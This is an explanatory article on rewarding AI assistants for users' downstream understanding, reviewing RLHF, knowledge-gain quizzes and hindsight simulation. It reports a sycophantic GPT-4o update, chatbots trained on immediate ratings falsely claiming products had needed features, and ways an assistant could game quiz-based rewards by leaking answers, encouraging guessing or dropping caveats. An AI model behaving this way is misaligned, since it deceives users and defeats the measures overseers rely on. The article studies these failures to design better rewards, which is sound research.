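# Rewarding AI assistants for users' understanding when there is no answer key

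## What is being scored, and why there is no answer key

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT is a language model, a program that produces text, which its developers have trained further to answer people in conversation. Much of this further training aims to increase a number called the reward. The model writes a reply, a procedure scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The reward currently measures the reply itself, but developers could instead base it on the user's downstream understanding, meaning what the person can explain, predict, decide or do without the assistant after the conversation.

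Rewarding an assistant for a user's understanding is fairly simple when there is a test with known answers. A pupil talks to the assistant about fractions, then solves fraction problems alone, and the marks are used to train the assistant. But people also ask assistants questions that no such test covers, such as whether to take a job or whether a housing policy works.

### Ratings and checkable answers

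The older of the two main training methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it in three steps. First, developers train a model to answer questions. Next, they collect people's choices between pairs of replies to the same prompt and use those choices to train a reward model, a second network that gives any reply a single score. Finally, the assistant writes replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the assistant to earn higher scores, usually with a penalty for drifting far from its starting point.

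The standard reward model rests on a formula for paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model. If r_A and r_B are the scores of replies A and B, then

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

When two replies have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being picked. A one-point lead raises the probability for the higher-scoring reply to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The only human evidence in the formula is which reply a person picked when reading them. A reward model therefore predicts immediate ratings, the judgements that users or raters give before they have acted on a reply.

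A 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, shows what such ratings can miss. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Before release, the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI relied on the users' reaction, released the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. The update also included other changes, so the clicks were probably only part of the cause.

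The newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), replaces the forecast with an automatic check. Lambert's example is the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A program extracts the final answer from the reply and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For computer code, the program runs the code against test cases. Lambert contrasts this with a request to explain opportunity cost, which has no definitive answer, so someone has to judge the explanation's clarity, accuracy and completeness.

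Most conversation resembles the second request. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) describes success on such open-ended tasks as ambiguous and many-sided, and notes a shift to rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judging model applies to each reply. Lambert reprints one rubric for a request from a museum curator who wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. Its ten criteria range from providing "exactly five" objects to using language that stimulates curiosity. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) instead recasts open-ended tasks as multiple-choice questions, so that a program can again do the checking.

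All of these methods score text. A model that prints 77 is rewarded whether or not the reader could now add up the primes below 30, and a clear paragraph on opportunity cost can satisfy a rubric and leave the reader as confused as before. Scoring the user instead changes Lambert's contrast. An explanation of opportunity cost has no definitive correct version, but its reader can try to work out the opportunity cost of an unpaid internship, and a teacher can mark the attempt. Scoring the user therefore provides an answer key in some cases that had none, but the problem remains hard when nobody can mark the user's answer either.

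### From conversation to score

Every proposal for rewarding understanding has the same parts. A user arrives in some state of knowledge and belief, has a conversation, and leaves in a possibly different state. Nobody can observe these states directly, so the user faces a probe: any task that reveals understanding, such as a question, a decision or a request to explain. A grader, which may be a person, a panel, a program or another model, turns the response into a score S. The gain is the user's score minus a baseline, and the reward is the expected gain:

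reward = E[ S(after the conversation) − S(baseline) ]

E is the average over users, their questions, the ways a conversation might run, and the choice of probe. The baseline is either the same user's score before the conversation or the score of a comparable user who had no assistant. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) uses the second baseline to measure machine explanations, subtracting the mean performance of people who studied only examples from that of a similar group who studied the explanation.

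The baseline affects whether the reward is positive or negative. Without it, an assistant that leaves people worse off than no assistant would still get a positive reward, and recent experiments suggest that this is a realistic worry. The baseline doesn't change how two replies to the same user rank, because it subtracts the same amount from both.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the second, participants solved three easy fraction problems alone, then eleven more, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar and some without, and then a last three with no assistant for anyone. People with the assistant did better while they had it. On the last three problems they solved 71%, against 77% for people who had never had it. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, gave 76%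 against 89%. (The first experiment showed a wider gap on fractions, 57% against 74%, but its exclusion rule removed weak participants from the control group while the assistant's answers let equally weak ones through in the other.)

The fraction study also shows why a score from before the conversation is a poor baseline on its own. Thirty-seven participants had access to the assistant but reported not using it. Their solve rate still rose by 11 percentage points from the pretest, although the final problems were harder. The group is small and self-selected, but practice and the corrections that appeared after each mistake are a likely cause of the improvement. Scoring the assistant on before-and-after gains would have given it credit for this improvement.

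Not every assistant does harm. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had 111 people finish a game of Othello with an assistant and 100 people finish one without. The assisted players ended with an average of 27.26 of the 64 discs, and the others with 21.52. Everyone then played two more boards alone, and the lead shrank to 0.25 discs (95% confidence interval −0.58 to +1.09). The assisted group still rated its own success on those boards higher, at 2.95 against 2.51, so asking people how well they did can't replace measuring their performance against a comparison group.

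*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a trial by Bastani and colleagues with roughly 1,000 high-school students, in which unrestricted GPT-4 raised practice scores by 48% but lowered later unaided exam scores by 17%, relative to students without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) found that forecasts of unaided performance on logic puzzles were too high when based on assisted performance. The probe of a user's understanding therefore has to come after the user stops working with the assistant.

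### Three ways to lack a key

A grader can mark a user's answers about fractions or Othello positions against an answer key, but three invented users have no such key. An answer key is a set of correct answers fixed independently of the assistant.

A hospital nurse has a job offer from a private clinic, with better pay and regular hours but a longer commute and none of the emergency work she enjoys. Whether she should accept depends on what matters to her, and another nurse with the same offer could rightly decide the other way. Parts of her question have answers, such as her pay after tax, her notice period and whether her pension carries over. But no one can know yet whether she will be glad she moved, and one proposal, hindsight reward, delays scoring a reply until after the real or simulated consequences of acting on it. There is also no one with the same offer and the same life to compare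 her with, so a developer can estimate the assistant's effect only as an average over many people with different decisions.

A master's student in ecology wants to know why the number of swifts has halved in one town but not in the next. A correct answer presumably exists and doesn't depend on her preferences, but nobody knows it yet. The assistant's guess can't serve as the answer key because it is also in question. A grader can still check whether the student reports earlier studies accurately, whether her statistical test suits her counts, and whether her explanation predicts anything that next summer's count could contradict.

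A tenant who can vote in a local referendum on rent control asks an assistant to explain the policy. Well-informed people disagree about it, partly because research hasn't settled what it does to the supply of housing and partly because they differ on how to weigh tenants already in their homes against people still looking for one, so more facts will not necessarily end the dispute. A grader can check what the proposal covers, what increases it allows and what a particular study measured, but not the overall verdict. A grader who marks the verdict anyway is relying on an imported view, which is an opinion, either the assistant's or the grader's, treated as the correct answer without independent grounds.

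An assistant rewarded only for the checkable parts of a user's understanding would tend to drill people on facts and neglect what they came for help with. Scoring those parts alone is still better than nothing, because a nurse who has her notice period wrong has not understood her situation, even though she came for help with something else.

### Approval and understanding come apart

Ratings could stand in for the missing answer key if people approved of replies in proportion to how much they gained from them. Two experiments tested whether they do, using problems for which the researchers had the answers.

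Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited high-school graduates to judge a model's answers to physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The problems were hard enough that most participants could not solve them alone. Each person saw eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus of $0.25 for each correct verdict. There were five groups of 25, one of which saw only the answer. The other four also saw, respectively, the model's raw reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), a summary of that trace, a one-sided explanation arguing that the answer was right, and a two-sided explanation arguing for and against it. Participants with an explanation also reported whether it had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer.

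| Shown with the answer | Rated helpful | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | n/a | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| One-sided explanation | 83.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Two-sided explanation | 72.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of reasoning | 64.0% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 56.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |

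Participants found the one-sided explanation by far the most helpful, but those who read it accepted more wrong answers than any other group. The trace was rated least helpful, yet its readers tied for the highest share of correct verdicts. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time. Their verdicts were correct 55.8% of the time in those cases, compared with 66.7% when they found the trace unhelpful. With the one-sided and two-sided explanations, participants gave more accurate verdicts when they found the explanation helpful.

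Each group made only about 200 judgements, so the difference between 58.3% and 60.4% comes to about four judgements, and even the gap in wrong answers accepted, 58.0% against 46.9%, could be chance. The group with no explanation did worst on what Palod and colleagues call false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, at 47.3%. This fits poorly with the idea that explanations simply mislead people. The study does support the narrower claim that ratings of helpfulness differed by more than 26 points between kinds of explanation, with no matching difference in how well people could tell right answers from wrong. A developer who chose by rating would have picked the one-sided explanation without making users any better at telling them apart.

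Ai and colleagues tested teaching directly by having participants learn to find a faulty gate in an electrical circuit. The strategy was to choose the test that came closest to halving the number of gates that could still be faulty. A program had learned this strategy from examples, and several language models turned it into plain-English explanations. Three models, two of which had also written explanations, acted as judges and rated the results higher than what a single model wrote when prompted directly. In two further domains, a game and a sorting task, the judges also preferred the new explanations to hand-written templates, even though such templates had helped people learn in earlier trials.

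The human trial recruited 150 people and analysed 144. Forty learned from practice and feedback alone, 62 also read the machine explanations, and 42 read short explanations by experts. Everyone then faced five problems on circuits, five on blocked water pipes and five on searching an ordered list. Each answer was scored on how much information the chosen test would yield. The three groups did not differ reliably on any of the three problem types (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41). Among the 56 people who had started well, the experts' explanations beat self-learning on circuits by a large margin (about one standard deviation), and the machine explanations did not. This was an exploratory analysis of a small subgroup. Ai and colleagues suspect that length explains the difference, because the experts stated the core rule briefly and the judges did not penalise the more elaborate machine versions.

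With groups this small, the study could have missed a modest benefit. The approval also came from models rather than learners, so the result is more relevant to rubrics and model judges than to thumbs-up buttons. Together with the false-trust study, it suggests that neither a user's sense of having been helped nor a model's opinion of an explanation is a reliable measure of what the user can do afterwards. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) reaches a similar view from the wider literature on explanations, where how explainable people find a system correlates closely with their trust in it but only modestly with their accuracy on the task.

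### When a user only wants the answer

Many people consult an assistant to get answers rather than to understand. In the second fraction experiment by Liu and colleagues, 61% of those with the assistant said they had used it mainly to get answers, and 27% for hints or clarification. Asking for answers can be a reasonable choice for someone who only wants a good immediate result. In the Othello study, players who more often asked for solutions tended to score higher while they had the assistant (a correlation of +0.375) and lower once it was gone (−0.222).

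Rewarding an assistant for gains in understanding makes sense only when the user wants to understand or will need to. Someone who needs a train time or a formatted spreadsheet does not need a lesson or a quiz, and an assistant rewarded for such gains in every conversation would learn to withhold plain answers from people who had asked for them. The student will have to defend her thesis in person, and the nurse will have to live with her choice and perhaps explain it to her family. The tenant's case is less clear. She may want to weigh the arguments herself, or she may want two sentences before the polls close, so the assistant should ask her which.

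## Comprehension questions before and after the conversation

The most direct way to test a user's understanding is to give them the same short quiz before and after they talk to the assistant. In *KnowledgeGain*, Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026) developed such a quiz for science news written by language models. Their participants read articles instead of having conversations, but a developer could score an assistant's replies in the same way.

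### Six questions from one abstract

For each quiz, a language model writes six questions about the abstract of a scientific paper, two at each of three levels of difficulty. The easiest two are true-or-false questions that the abstract answers directly. The middle two are multiple-choice questions with four possible answers, and the abstract states the right one. The hardest two have the same format, but the reader has to infer the answer by combining statements from the abstract. Every question also has the option "I do not know".

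A model then checks each question against the abstract and replaces any that needs outside knowledge or has more than one plausible answer. The rules also exclude questions about researchers, dates and methods. For their first human study, Soós and colleagues also checked the questions by hand.

Readers first answer six questions from what they already know. They then read the article and answer the same questions again without going back to it. "I do not know" earns no mark, just like a wrong answer, but the researchers record it separately. When a reader later gets the question right, this record shows whether they learned something new or corrected a mistaken belief.

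### Raw and normalized gain

The raw gain is the share of correct answers after reading minus the share before. It has a ceiling, because someone who starts with five of six right can gain only one. Soós and colleagues therefore also compute a normalized gain, which the physicist Richard Hake made popular in 1998 for comparing physics courses:

g = (after − before) / (1 − before)

Suppose a reader answers two of six questions correctly before reading and five afterwards. Her raw gain is 3/6, or 0.50. She learned three of the four answers she had missed, so her normalized gain is 0.50 / 0.67 = 0.75. A reader who goes from four correct answers to five has a raw gain of 0.17 but a normalized gain of 0.50.

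The formula works poorly near the top of the scale. A reader who slips from five right answers out of six to four gets −1, and one who starts with a perfect score gets no score, because the formula divides by zero. *Best Practices for Administering Concept Inventories* (2014) describes two ways to calculate a group's result, either applying the formula to the group's average scores or computing it for each person and averaging the results. If one reader rises from two right answers to five and another slips from five to four, the first method gives +0.40 and the second −0.125. For whole classes the two methods usually come within 5% of each other, but a reward based on a handful of users per reply could be positive under one method and negative under the other.

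Normalized gain can also favour groups that start with higher scores. Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, found this bias in the scores of 4,551 students on 89 university courses, though an earlier analysis they cite found the opposite bias. A bias towards high scorers can arise because, on a six-question test, one more right answer adds 0.20 to the normalized gain of a reader who began with one right and 0.50 to that of a reader who began with four. A developer who pooled normalized gains over all users could end up rewarding an assistant mostly for teaching people who already knew a lot. Comparing replies only among users with the same starting score avoids this, and raw and normalized gain then rank the replies identically.

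### Thirty students and three formats

Soós and colleagues first tested whether the measure could tell more informative texts from less informative ones. For each of 30 research topics, they found three texts: the paper's abstract, an article from the news site ScienceAlert, and a post or thread promoting the paper on X. Thirty science and engineering undergraduates each read about ten topics in each format, with the formats rotated between groups. The quizzes had 180 questions in total.

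| Format | Score after reading | Raw gain (points) | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| News article | 80.3% | 58.6 | 168 seconds |
| Abstract | 75.2% | 54.0 | 92 seconds |
| Post or thread | 48.6% | 26.7 | 36 seconds |

Readers learned clearly more from news articles and abstracts than from posts, and the difference between articles and abstracts could be due to chance. The low score for posts is unsurprising, since the questions came from the abstracts and a short post omits many of the facts the questions cover. But readers gained the most per minute from posts, about 44 points, compared with 35 for abstracts and 21 for news articles. Raw gain doesn't account for the user's time, so an assistant trained on it would probably learn to write long replies.

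### A simulated reader

Testing every generated article on people would cost too much, so Soós and colleagues built a simulated user. The language model GPT-4o-mini simulates five types of student, such as a confident guesser and a cautious reader who retains only the gist. The mix of types follows the answer patterns of the thirty real students.

The simulated student also has a memory bottleneck. After reading, the model writes a brief note of what such a student would remember, then answers the second quiz from that note without seeing the article. It can choose "I do not know". The model gives a probability for each option, and a program draws one answer at random according to those probabilities, a technique called verbalized sampling. The researchers added these parts one at a time and compared the answers with those of the real students.

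| Who answered | "I do not know" | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real students | 24.1% | 35.2% | 40.7% |
| Model answering directly | 0.0% | 91.6% | 8.4% |
| Student types added | 0.0% | 90.2% | 9.8% |
| Memory note added | 0.0% | 77.6% | 22.4% |
| "I do not know" allowed | 38.6% | 52.9% | 8.5% |
| Answers drawn by verbalized sampling | 30.8% | 38.2% | 31.0% |
| Finished simulator | 30.4% | 39.1% | 30.5% |

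Telling the model to act like a student made almost no difference. Balog and Bakken (2026) found the same in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* when they compared simulated pupils with 2,359 real ones. The memory bottleneck helped somewhat, but most of the improvement came from letting the model be unsure.

The close match in totals overstates the simulator's accuracy, partly because Soós and colleagues tuned it on the same students' answers. A simulator can also get the overall share of right answers correct while being wrong about which texts teach more. The correlation between simulated and human gains was −0.06 when the model answered directly and only 0.26 with verbalized sampling.

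### Choosing training articles by simulated gain

The researchers used the simulator to filter training data. A model wrote several candidate articles for each abstract, the simulator estimated the gain from each, and the researchers kept articles with a positive estimate. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, to imitate these articles. This was not reinforcement learning, because the model was never rewarded for an article it wrote.

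A second human study compared the trained model with a strong alternative, in which the same base model drafted an article and then revised it. The study covered 20 topics and produced 640 reader-article pairs.

| Articles from | Before | After | Raw gain | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft and revision | 0.410 | 0.855 | 0.446 | 0.719 |
| Model trained on filtered articles | 0.424 | 0.881 | 0.457 | 0.777 |
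| p-value of the difference | n/a | 0.032 | 0.695 | 0.048 |

The difference in raw gain is about one extra right answer for every fifteen articles and could easily be due to chance. The difference in normalized gain just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance, and a statistical model that allowed for differences between readers and topics gave stronger evidence for it (p = 0.015). The size of this difference also depends on the method of averaging. Applying the formula to the average scores in the table gives 0.754 and 0.793, which shrinks the gap from 0.058 to 0.039. The evidence therefore supports a small improvement at most.

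The study also does not show that the filter caused the benefit. No human read articles from a model trained on the unfiltered collection, so the benefit may have come from the extra training itself. The study compared filtered and unfiltered training only with the simulator, which estimated a larger gain with filtering (0.168 against 0.149).

Given the abstract and both articles, readers preferred the trained model's article 87% of the time. In this case people also learned more from the trained model's articles, but a developer who saw only the 87% would have badly overestimated how much more.

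Simulated and human gains again matched poorly from topic to topic. Filtering can still work despite this, because errors on single articles partly cancel out over a large collection. The mismatch is a bigger problem for reinforcement learning, which pushes a model towards replies the simulator overrates. Soós and colleagues left reinforcement learning to future work and warned that a model might adapt to the generated questions or to quirks of the simulator.

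### Explanations for different backgrounds

A quiz before the conversation shows what a user already knows, but this helps only if the assistant can adjust its explanation to match. Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ELI-WHY*. They collected 13,392 "why" questions, such as why leaves change colour in the fall, and had GPT-4 answer each at elementary school, high school and graduate school levels.

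In the first of two human studies, raters acting as teachers read explanations for 400 of the questions and judged which level each one suited. Their judgements matched the intended level about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and they placed most explanations at high-school level. For 40 questions, the researchers also picked explanations from the web by hand, and the raters' judgements of these matched the intended level 79% of the time.

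The second study asked adults with different levels of education whether an explanation introduced a concept that was new to them and, if so, whether it connected with something they already knew. An explanation counted as informative only if it did both. GPT-4's explanations were about 20% less informative than the hand-picked ones in relative terms. Physics graduates did worst, finding an informative explanation at their own level for only 19% of the questions. The study relied on people's own reports of learning and used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so its figures are weak evidence about current models.

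Joshi and colleagues' two conditions still help in interpreting quiz scores. A user's score won't rise if the explanation is too simple, because they already knew the answers, or if it is too advanced, because they still don't know them afterwards. The gain is zero in both cases, but the first quiz score distinguishes them.

Conversation may help a chatbot adjust its explanations to the reader. In *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), 50 people without medical training read three expert-written summaries of medical research. For three other topics, they asked a chatbot at least three questions before it wrote them a summary. Their comprehension scores averaged 9.03 with the experts' summaries and 9.83 with the chatbot's. Everyone read the experts' summaries first, so practice may explain part of the difference. Participants' ratings of the summaries barely correlated with their comprehension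 scores (at most 0.08 in either direction).

### Questions about a dispute

*KnowledgeGain* uses the abstract as the answer key, so if the study is wrong, readers earn marks for learning its mistake. The checking rules make this worse by rejecting questions that contain words such as "reported" or "the study". In the prompt's examples, a question about which chemical has the strongest association with oral cancers passes, but a version about the strongest reported association fails. This produces natural questions about science news, but on a contested topic it would turn one side's claim into a fact that the user must accept.

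Parts of most conversations have a source text. The nurse has two employment contracts, the ecology student has earlier papers on swifts, and the tenant has the wording of the rent-control proposal. *Learning Through Dialogue* (Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka, 2026) used news articles as source texts when 152 people in the United States and India discussed issues such as crime and unemployment with a chatbot. Participants answered the same knowledge questions before and after each of 397 conversations.

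When no text settles the matter, the answer key can instead record who in the dispute makes which claim and why, what remains uncertain, which facts would change a conclusion, and what an explanation left out. The tenant could answer four questions of this kind.

One question is *Why do most economists who study rent control expect it to do harm overall, and why do many people support it anyway?* The tenant gets one mark for the supply argument, that owners and builders will offer fewer homes if they can't charge as much, and one for a reason that supporters actually give. Supporters and opponents of the proposal can both earn full marks. The answer key comes from research on what people believe. Lopez-Mayan describes a very strong academic consensus that the overall effects are negative, alongside strong public support. Müller, in *Why Do People Demand Rent Control*, finds that concerns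 about fairness and people's own finances are important in explaining that support.

One question could ask a tenant which point economists still dispute, the yearly increase the proposal allows or whether rent control can increase the number of affordable homes. The second answer earns a mark. Mason argues in *Economists* that economic theory alone does not settle whether rent control can do this, because a cap could create affordable homes in an area that had none, even if builders then built less. To keep the grader's opinion out, the answer key would list a point as disputed only if researchers had published arguments on both sides. Calling a point disputed can still mislead when most economists hold one view, so a tenant who knows which view that is should earn another mark.

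*Landlords in a similar town sold a tenth of their rented flats after a cap. Does this bear more on the claim that caps reduce the supply of rented homes, or on the claim that long-standing tenants deserve protection?* The tenant earns the mark by choosing supply, whatever they conclude about the proposal. In Müller's experiment, information about supply and prices lowered support for rent control, and one treatment narrowed the gap between left and right by about a third. So facts can change people's views without bringing them to agreement, and a grader who gave marks for changing one's mind would be rewarding persuasion.

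*Which of these groups did the explanation not discuss: current tenants, people looking for a home, or small landlords?* Before the conversation, the developer lists the affected groups and main arguments from both campaigns' material. The grader finds the right answer by checking this list against the transcript. Users can't answer this question before the conversation, so the baseline would have to be the score expected from guessing or the score of users who received a different explanation. An assistant could also easily exploit the question by leaving one obvious gap and pointing it out. A safer version would count how many items on the list the tenant can name at the end, including any that the assistant only mentioned skipping.

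### Higher scores without more understanding

Training an assistant on any of these quizzes would encourage it to focus its teaching on the questions. In the study by Furniturewala and colleagues, the chatbot's instructions contained the test questions and a rule against giving final answers. An assistant rewarded for scores on the second quiz would learn to get around that rule. Keeping the questions out of its instructions is not enough, because a user who has just taken the first quiz can ask it for the answers. Drawing the two quizzes from a larger pool, so that few questions appear in both, makes those answers much less useful.

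The marking also rewards guessing. In a *KnowledgeGain* quiz, someone who answers at random can expect two right out of six, while someone who honestly chooses "I do not know" every time gets none. The thirty students averaged about 21% before reading, below the 33% expected from guessing. An assistant could therefore produce a raw gain of 0.33 just by making people confident enough to guess. This is plausible because Furniturewala and colleagues found that when more of the chatbot's text was explanation, users' confidence rose partly regardless of how much they reflected, but their knowledge rose only to the extent that they engaged with the material. Subtracting one mark for a wrong true-or-false answer and a third of a mark for a wrong answer to a four-option question would reduce the expected reward for guessing to zero.

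Nuance is harder to protect. Soós and colleagues acknowledge that a system trained on knowledge gain might cut uncertainty and scientific caution to make questions about its text easier to answer. Readers may not object to these cuts. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), science and engineering readers favoured a model's simplified summaries for understanding in 73 of 92 judgements, although the model had sometimes replaced exact technical terms with vague paraphrases. It is easier to write a true-or-false question about the claim "Rent control reduces the supply of housing" than about how one law affected one type of building in one city, and an assistant that dropped the qualifications would lose no marks unless some of the questions tested them.

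A user may also answer correctly just by remembering a phrase. Four of the six questions in *KnowledgeGain* require only this kind of recall, and readers take the second quiz shortly after reading. Weak wrong options make it even easier to answer correctly without understanding. *From Model to Classroom* (2025) found that a model's questions for Portuguese schoolchildren were broadly as good as human-written ones, but that pupils chose the wrong options more often in the human-written questions.

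Different tests of memory can lead to different conclusions about which text is better. In *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 150 people read medical summaries written by GPT-4 or by humans. Readers of the human versions did better on multiple-choice questions, but when participants wrote down what they remembered, the two kinds of summary did not differ reliably. Asking people to explain the topic in their own words would test more than either method, but their answers would be harder to mark.

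Whoever selects the questions also considerably influences the result. For *ReLay*, a model wrote ten questions per medical abstract, and three medical annotators each chose the best four. On a shared sample, the overlap between two annotators' choices (shared questions divided by all questions either had chosen) averaged 41%, compared with about 27% for random choices. Several questions may be equally good, so low agreement doesn't necessarily mean the annotators were careless, but a different annotator would have set a noticeably different test.

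On political subjects, the choice of questions can affect which side looks ignorant. An American survey of economic knowledge counted disagreement with "Rent control leads to housing shortages" as a wrong answer, and people on the left scored much worse on its eight questions than people on the right. In *Economic Enlightenment Revisited*, Buturovic and Klein later added nine questions that challenged conservative and libertarian beliefs, and the results no longer showed that the left knew less.

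## Rewarding advice by what happens after the user acts on it

A quiz can test whether the nurse knows her notice period, but she came to the assistant to decide about a job. The quality of the advice seems to depend on how her decision turns out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training method based on this idea, called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. A model simulates what happens after the user acts on a reply before a grader rates the reply.

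### Foresight and hindsight

Someone who rates advice before acting on it has to predict how it will work out, and the advice itself influences the prediction. If a chatbot tells a shopper that a cheap television has every feature she wants, she expects to be happy with it and gives the chatbot a high rating. If the claim is false, she finds out only after she has given the rating. Training on such ratings therefore rewards replies that make people optimistic, whether or not the optimism is justified.

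Liang and colleagues define a user's utility as the sum of the rewards she receives once she starts acting:

U = Σ γ^t · r(s_t, a_t; θ)

Here s_t is the state of the world at step t, a_t is what she does, θ stands for her preferences, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Write z for her state of mind when the conversation ends, and EU(s, z; θ) for the utility she can expect if the world is really in state s and she acts on z. There are then two ways to value the conversation:

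foresight value = E[ EU(s, z; θ) ], with s drawn from b(s | z)

hindsight value = E[ EU(s, z; θ) ], with s drawn from P_W(s)

The foresight and hindsight values differ only in where s comes from. In the foresight value, it comes from b(s | z), the user's own beliefs about the world, which the reply has just shaped. In the hindsight value, it comes from P_W, the distribution given by a world model, which is a language model that simulates outcomes. If the developer leaves the conversation out of the world model's prompt, the reply can't change P_W. The reply still affects the hindsight value through z, because it changes what the user chooses. So the assistant can raise its score only by leading users to choices that turn out well in the simulation.

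The argument holds even if the world model is inaccurate. A poor model makes mistakes about televisions, but nothing the assistant tells the customer can cause those mistakes, so it has no reason to lie. The mistakes still matter, because the assistant will steer people towards whatever the world model overrates.

The method can also give some reward for a pleasant manner, because the grader sees the conversation as well as the simulated outcome.

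An expert who predicts the outcome of advice is still judging it before the user has acted on it. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Gives Advice*, took 50 posts from a Reddit forum on self-discipline and had people with experience of giving advice, such as teachers and fitness coaches, compare the best-rated comments with replies by GPT-4o and GPT-5. The raters ranked the models' advice higher, and the gap widened when they considered long-term benefit. But nobody checked whether the advice helped anyone, and the raters based their forecasts on the same text they were judging.

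### One television

In the main experiment by Liang and colleagues, a customer wants a product with one essential feature at the lowest possible price. The customer's utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacks the feature. For buying a product that has it, utility is the lowest price at which the feature was available, divided by the price paid.

One simulated customer needed a television with 8K resolution. The shop had three sets, and only the chatbot could see their details. Set A had 8K and cost $1,860, set B had no resolution specified and cost $1,010, and set C had 8K and cost $1,438.

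| Purchase | Calculation | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| C | 1,438 / 1,438 | 1.00 |
| A | 1,438 / 1,860 | 0.77 |
| Nothing | n/a | 0.00 |
| B | no confirmed 8K | −1.00 |

A chatbot trained on immediate ratings said B had 8K and was the cheapest choice, and the customer bought it. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C. Each customer left believing they had found the cheapest 8K set, so each would have predicted a utility of 1. The deceived customer also thought they had saved $428. If the customers gave ratings at that moment, the honest chatbot couldn't score higher than the other one and may well score lower, but its simulated outcome is two points better.

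Even with hindsight, a grader can miss that the customer had a better option. In most of the experiments, the grader learned only about the product the customer had bought, which Liang and colleagues call partial hindsight. In one failure they report, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot mentioned only the more expensive one. The customer bought it and got what they needed. The formula gives this purchase a utility of 770/950, or 0.81, but a grader who doesn't know about the cheaper model has no reason to lower the reply's score.

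### Training on simulated outcomes

Liang and colleagues ran the experiment in three settings, which were a marketplace, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Each setting had ten categories, such as televisions or Italian restaurants. The customer always chose among three options, each with a price and eight features. The description of a feature could be positive, negative or missing.

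The assistants were two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customer and served as the world model and the grader. For each setting, it compared pairs of conversations and picked the more satisfactory one in each pair, giving 10,000 pairs for training and 1,000 for validation. The test set had another 1,200 cases. The researchers trained assistants in two ways, by fitting a reward model and optimising against it with the PPO algorithm, and by adjusting the assistant directly on the pairs with DPO.

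In the marketplace, immediate ratings rose steadily during training while true utility fell. The table shows Llama-2-7B's results after PPO, with the customer's satisfaction rescaled to a range of −1 to 1.

| Grader's information | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Conversation and outcome, simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Conversation and outcome, simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

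Since no purchase can score below −1, an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the customers bought something that didn't meet their requirement. These customers were almost as satisfied as the scale allows. In the last row, the small model was worse at simulating outcomes but still brought utility above zero, which supports the claim that a crude simulation can remove the incentive to deceive. The hindsight results are still far from perfect, because a utility of 0.18 is only a little better than the score if no customer bought anything.

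The simulated customers might have been more gullible than real ones, so Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people online. Each received a shopping scenario with a requirement, asked one of two chatbots questions from a fixed list, and decided whether to buy. They rated the chatbot immediately, and buyers rated it again after learning whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and a return counted as regret.

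| Chatbot trained on | First rating (of 5) | Rating after outcome | True utility | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People couldn't tell the chatbots apart when they first rated them but clearly preferred the honest one later. This is good evidence that real shoppers believe the false claims too. However, the study used only ten scenarios, participants worked from assigned requirements rather than their own, and none of them had to keep and use a television they chose.

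The honesty partly carried over to other tasks. Liang and colleagues trained models only on the marketplace, then tested them on existing benchmarks. On question answering in HaluEval, which tests whether models recognise invented content, Llama-3-8B's accuracy was 0.57 before this training, 0.50 after training on immediate ratings and 0.58 after training with hindsight. Its averages on the hallucination tasks in another benchmark, TrustLLM, were 0.44, 0.43 and 0.50, in the same order. A measure of how much answers shifted to suit the user's preferences barely changed, at 68.5%, 70.0% and 66.7%. Hindsight training therefore avoided the losses seen with immediate ratings and modestly improved on the original model.

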